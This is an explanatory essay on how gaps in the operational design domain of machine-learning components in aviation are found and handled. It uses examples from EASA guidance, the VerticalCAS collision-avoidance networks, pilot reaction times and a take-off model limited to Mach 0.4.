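Data collection and training can reveal limits that nobody reviewing the operational design domain (ODD) could have predicted. For the take-off model, data from airports below sea level were too scarce, so engineers restricted the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. Nobody at system level had asked for this limit, but systems engineers need to know about it because aircraft will still take off from airports below sea level, such as Schiphol.

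### Derived requirements

The 0-foot limit is a derived requirement, one that emerges during design and may not trace to a higher-level requirement. EASA expects such requirements to arise from data management, training and the implementation of the trained model. Under objective DA-08, the applicant documents that it has provided all of them to the system-level processes, including the safety assessment. Under DA-09, it documents that it has validated them and determined how they affect the system's requirements and the safety assessment.

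DA-09 matters because a supplier could comply with DA-08 by sending the manufacturer a long training report that mentions the 0-foot limit once, and somebody would still have to work out the consequences. EASA wants reviewers to identify the function that each derived requirement supports, so that they can classify the possible failures by severity. The 0-foot limit requires an alternative function below sea level. This function may run for only a few seconds at a few airports, but if crews use the output to decide whether to abandon a take-off, a wrong output from it is as dangerous as one from the model.

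Some derived requirements start as technical simplifications. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes VerticalCAS, an open-source vertical adviser inspired by an early version of ACAS X. Its table of advisories covers intruders that climb or descend at up to 6,000 feet per minute. The networks that replace the table have no input for the intruder's vertical rate, because the researchers studied only level intruders and wanted simpler networks. This simplification is reasonable in research, but in an aircraft it would amount to a requirement that every intruder fly level, which a safety assessor would probably reject.

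### Four responses to a gap

When the ODD covers less than the function needs, engineers have four main options, and EASA does not prescribe which to choose. The last column of the table lists who would normally have to decide, although the applicant remains answerable to EASA in every case.

| Response | For | Against | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict operations and revise the ConOps | Quick, with no new technology | Users lose part of the function | Manufacturer, with operators |
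| Add a conventional function | Users keep the function, and established methods can verify the addition | Its output may be cruder, and the system has to manage the switch | Systems engineers |
| Change the sensors | Can supply information that the model lacks | New hardware, and old data may no longer be representative | Manufacturer and systems engineers |
| Collect data and retrain | Improves the model itself | Data may be rare, and developers have to repeat the tests | Constituent's developers, if the OD stays the same |

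A restriction works only if the crew can recognise the condition it refers to. Pilots can check the position of the sun before an approach, but not the contrast of the camera image. Engineers who find that a runway detector fails at low contrast therefore have to restate that limit as conditions pilots can check. Forbidding approaches in mist would be one such restriction, but it would remove only one cause of low contrast.

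PYCASX offers an example of a conventional addition. Its networks compress a large table of advisories but introduce some errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues, describes a proposed remedy called Safety Net, which combines the networks with small lookup tables so that no advisory is lost. The networks in VerticalCAS give the original table's advisory 94.9% of the time. If that share holds across the roughly 935,000 states in which the intruder flies level, the lookup tables would need about 48,000 corrections. They could correct only errors in copying the original table, not any wrong assumption on which that table rests.

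New sensors are easiest to add early because developers can update software iteratively but not aircraft hardware, as *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) points out. The source column in Werner and colleagues' ODD tables helps engineers judge whether the planned sensors are good enough while they can still change them.

Retraining is the natural choice when the model has the right inputs but too few examples. It cannot make up for a missing input. For example, a take-off model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot learn the effect of air temperature, however many hot days its training data includes.

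The constituent's developers are usually the first to discover a gap, and they may be tempted to narrow the ODD until their model passes its tests. They should not make that decision alone, because a narrower ODD takes part of the function away from the users.

### A reaction time of zero

The ODDs of both PYCASX networks fix the pilot's reaction time at 0 seconds, and the operational domain (OD) has no row for it. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that a system can give its advisories early enough only if it accounts for the pilot's reaction time.

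Collision-avoidance standards assume a longer response time. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), safe separation requires pilots to respond to a first advisory within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. If the system strengthens or reverses the advisory, they have 2.5 seconds and should use 0.35 g. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, report that TCAS II assumes the same values for the first response. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Standard Pilot Model also uses them.

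In the worst case that the PYCASX OD allows, each aircraft moves towards the other's altitude at 5,000 feet per minute. During the delay they close

10,000 ft/min × (5/60) min ≈ 833 ft.

The delay matters in milder encounters too. If a level aircraft receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, a 5-second delay leaves it 125 feet lower than an immediate response would. This difference is larger than the vertical threshold Julian and Kochenderfer use for a near midair collision, which they define as aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

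Changing the row in the ODD from 0 to 5 seconds would not change the advisories. To build VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer first calculate a score for every advisory in every state of an encounter, by repeatedly updating

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

Q is the score of advisory a in state s. R penalises near collisions and unnecessary alerts, and γ discounts later events. T is the probability that state s′ follows one second later. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory in each. The pilot's response affects the scores only through T, which describes how the aircraft moves after an advisory. A different response delay therefore requires a new T, new scores and a retrained network, because the network learns to reproduce the scores.

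Modelling the delay exactly takes a lot of computation. VerticalCAS already includes the previous advisory in each state. Tracking the last five advisories, with nine possibilities for each, would multiply the number of states by 9⁴, from 36.4 million to about 240 billion. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses an approximation that needs less computation, in which the aircraft follows the previous advisory instead of the current one. Since the system updates once a second, this models a delay of only about one second.

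*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) tests what happens when pilots respond later than the network's training assumed. The method calculates every state that an encounter could reach. It proves that no near midair collision can occur if pilots respond at once and accelerate within set limits, and the intruder flies level. The proof fails when pilots can delay their response by up to three seconds.

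In the paper's example, an aircraft slightly below an intruder receives an advisory to descend, but it keeps climbing during the delay and ends up above the intruder. The system then advises a climb, just as the pilot starts to follow the earlier advice to descend. This cycle can continue until the aircraft nearly collide. A rule that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once restores the proof for the three-second delay. The rule is a conventional addition and needs no retraining. The paper does not test the five-second delay that the standards assume.

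A complete correction for VCAS, the vertical network in PYCASX, would affect every level:

| Level | Current assumption | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ConOps | 5 s in Werner's thesis, no figure in the later paper | State the 5 s limit and the 2.5 s limit for later advisories, and add a scenario in which the pilots do not respond |
| OD | No row | Add response times and the acceleration that pilots use |
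| ODD | 0 s, constant | Add the same ranges, with a distribution and its source |
| Training data | Immediate response | Recalculate the advisories with the delay |
| Model | Trained for an immediate response | Retrain and test again |
| Safety assessment | No allowance for delay in the ODD | Estimate collision risk with late and missing responses |

The acceleration needs its own row because the OD requires only an aircraft capable of a third of g, while the standard response to a first advisory is a quarter of g. The standard figures also apply only to vertical advisories, so engineers would need another source of figures for HCAS, the horizontal network.

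The change can also affect other limits. If the designers want to keep 60 seconds of warning after the pilots respond, the time limit in the ODD becomes 65 seconds and the limit on relative altitude rises to about 10,830 feet. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots are 21.7 nautical miles apart 65 seconds before they meet, but the OD guarantees an ADS-B range of only 20 nautical miles. The designers would have to require a longer range, accept a lower maximum speed or give up some of the warning time.

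A single number also describes pilots' responses poorly. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when pilots deviate from the fixed response that engineers optimised a system for, and they extend the method to uncertain responses. Londner and Moss cite a study of US radar data in which pilots complied with only 41% of advisories to climb and 59% of advisories to descend. Many of those encounters were probably harmless, since about half of all TCAS advisories in another US analysis occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet. Still, the distribution in the ODD needs an entry for "no response". Radar recordings can help estimate how often that happens, but most of the radars in Londner and Moss's study measured each aircraft only every 4.6 seconds, which is too coarse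 for reaction times. Engineers would need flight recorders or simulator trials to measure those.

A manufacturer can shorten the delay in responding to advisories, although it cannot restrict a system to pilots who react instantly. Some autopilots follow advisories automatically. In a validation study for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's partnership for air traffic management research, automatic responses within 4 seconds brought significant additional safety benefits. The FAA notes that such autopilots may accelerate more gently than a pilot would, so the ODD would still need to specify both response time and acceleration. The ConOps would also change, because the pilots would supervise the manoeuvre.

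### Perfect GPS

Both ODDs also set GPS inaccuracy to "none", and the OD requires GPS without stating how accurate it must be. According to the FAA, certified systems issue advisories to climb or descend only after interrogating the other aircraft's transponder. The reply gives that aircraft's range, bearing and pressure altitude independently of its GPS receiver, so the advisories do not rely on broadcast positions.

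PYCASX could follow this example by adding an interrogator, a system-level change of sensors. For small errors, the OD could instead require a minimum accuracy, and the developers could train and test the networks with errors of that size. Julian and Kochenderfer show that their safety proofs can include sensor error. Training with small errors would not help against a false position several miles from the true one, so the interrogator is the stronger remedy.

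### Cargo aircraft above Mach 0.4

Some gaps appear only in service. In the take-off example, the constituent's specified domain stops at Mach 0.4, but Kaakai and colleagues note that cargo aircraft and other heavy types often exceed this speed. They suggest that the designers may have meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or that a requirement may be missing. If a requirement is missing, the domain in which the constituent actually operates extends to Mach 0.5.

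The flight records look the same whether the restriction was deliberate or a requirement is missing, so investigators have to consult the design documents. If the ConOps excludes cargo aircraft and someone recorded a reason for the limit, the restriction was deliberate. The failure is then whatever let a cargo operator use the function, perhaps a missing limitation in the flight manual. If the ConOps includes cargo aircraft, the requirement is missing. If the documents do not show which is the case, it seems safer to treat the requirement as missing, because operators had no way to know about a restriction.

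The ConOps should also define when take-off ends. An aircraft climbing at an indicated airspeed of 250 knots, the usual limit below 10,000 feet, reaches Mach 0.4 at about 3,200 feet in standard air. If the function stays on during the climb, ordinary airliners may leave the domain too.

Correcting a missing requirement could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers check that the recorded speeds are real and not the result of a data error.
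2. The manufacturer stops the model from receiving speeds above Mach 0.4, either by using an alternative function or by restricting cargo operations.
3. Systems engineers add cargo aircraft to the ConOps, and their speeds and take-off weights to the OD.
4. They extend the constituent's ODD to Mach 0.5 if the alternative function can cover the added range. The model's domain still ends at Mach 0.4.
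5. The data team collects take-offs by cargo aircraft at all speeds.
6. The developers retrain and test the model, then extend its domain and the monitor's limits.

The fifth step includes low speeds because cargo aircraft differ in more than their top speed. A heavier aircraft usually accelerates more slowly, so at Mach 0.3 it may need a different output from a lighter one at the same altitude. If weight affects the correct output, it should also be added to the ODD as a row and to the model as an input. If only the Mach limit were raised, cargo take-offs below Mach 0.4 would still look like ordinary data.

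### Why a wider ODD does not widen the model

Changing 0.4 to 0.5 in the model's ODD does not change the trained network. The network returns an output for any speed it receives, whether or not its training data included similar speeds.

Networks like those in VerticalCAS produce piecewise linear outputs, which continue in a straight line far enough beyond the training data. Suppose such a network predicts the distance an aircraft needs to stop, which grows roughly with the square of its speed. Even if the prediction and its slope are exactly right at Mach 0.4, a straight-line continuation makes the predicted distance at Mach 0.5 1.5 times the distance at Mach 0.4. The correct ratio is about 1.56, so the prediction is 4% too short. In practice, the prediction may already be wrong at Mach 0.4, so the error could be larger.

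The old test results would not reveal this error, since the test set has no examples above Mach 0.4. The change could even make the aircraft less safe, because a monitor would now pass an input of Mach 0.45 to a model that nobody has trained or tested at that speed, instead of sending it to the alternative function as it would under the old limit.

### When to stop refining the ODD

Since each round of training can reveal new limits, engineers need a rule for when to stop. EASA suggests they could stop once the model or the constituent meets certain performance requirements.

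If a performance target is the only stopping rule, engineers can meet it by shrinking the ODD. The runway detector that often fails in a low sun has an overall error rate of about 1.1%, and suppose the requirement is 0.5%. If the engineers exclude low sun from the ODD, the error rate falls to 0.1% and they can stop, although the detector is no better than before. The stopping rule should therefore also set a minimum share of the OD that the component must cover. Any excluded condition then becomes a derived requirement, and the systems engineers decide how to handle the 5% of approaches that are into a low sun.

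If the engineers adjust the ODD after each test on the same test set, they may end up with limits that suit those particular examples. Testing the final version on a fresh test set would guard against this.

### Drift and redevelopment

EASA's guidance covers only models that developers freeze at the time of approval, but a frozen model's surroundings still change while it is in service. EASA calls it "model drift" when the environment described by the OD or ODD moves away from the training data.

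Intruder behaviour could drift as airlines replace their collision avoidance equipment. The FAA now permits ACAS Xa alongside three older versions of TCAS II, and says it is designed to give fewer unwanted advisories. Intruders that carry ACAS Xa may manoeuvre less often, or at different times, than those in older recordings. Their vertical rates would still be within the ODD's limit of 5,000 feet per minute, so only a comparison of distributions could reveal the change. Developers can collect data and retrain if the new behaviour is inside the OD, but if it is outside, someone first has to decide whether the system should support it.

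*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* proposes to make this feedback routine. It adds an operations phase to EASA's W-shaped process, the planned sequence of learning-assurance steps. The idea comes from DevOps, in which software teams use operational experience to release frequent updates. Engineers would re-evaluate the constituent and, if necessary, the whole architecture in response to data from service. The top-level requirements would stay fixed so that separately developed subsystems remain compatible, but each subsystem's own requirements could change.

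This division works for a correction within the existing OD, such as adding winter images for a runway detector. It works less well for the reaction-time and cargo examples because both corrections change the OD itself, so engineers would have to revise the fixed list and check the other subsystems that depend on it.

Approval is another obstacle. The proposal notes that two earlier reports on the W-shaped process left changes after certification for future work. EASA expects strict version control, so that only tested and approved models enter service, and its paper for the Asia-Pacific conference lists configuration control among the elements of AI assurance. During an update, part of a fleet might carry the old take-off model, limited to Mach 0.4, while the rest carries one approved up to Mach 0.5. Each aircraft needs the monitor limits for its own model.
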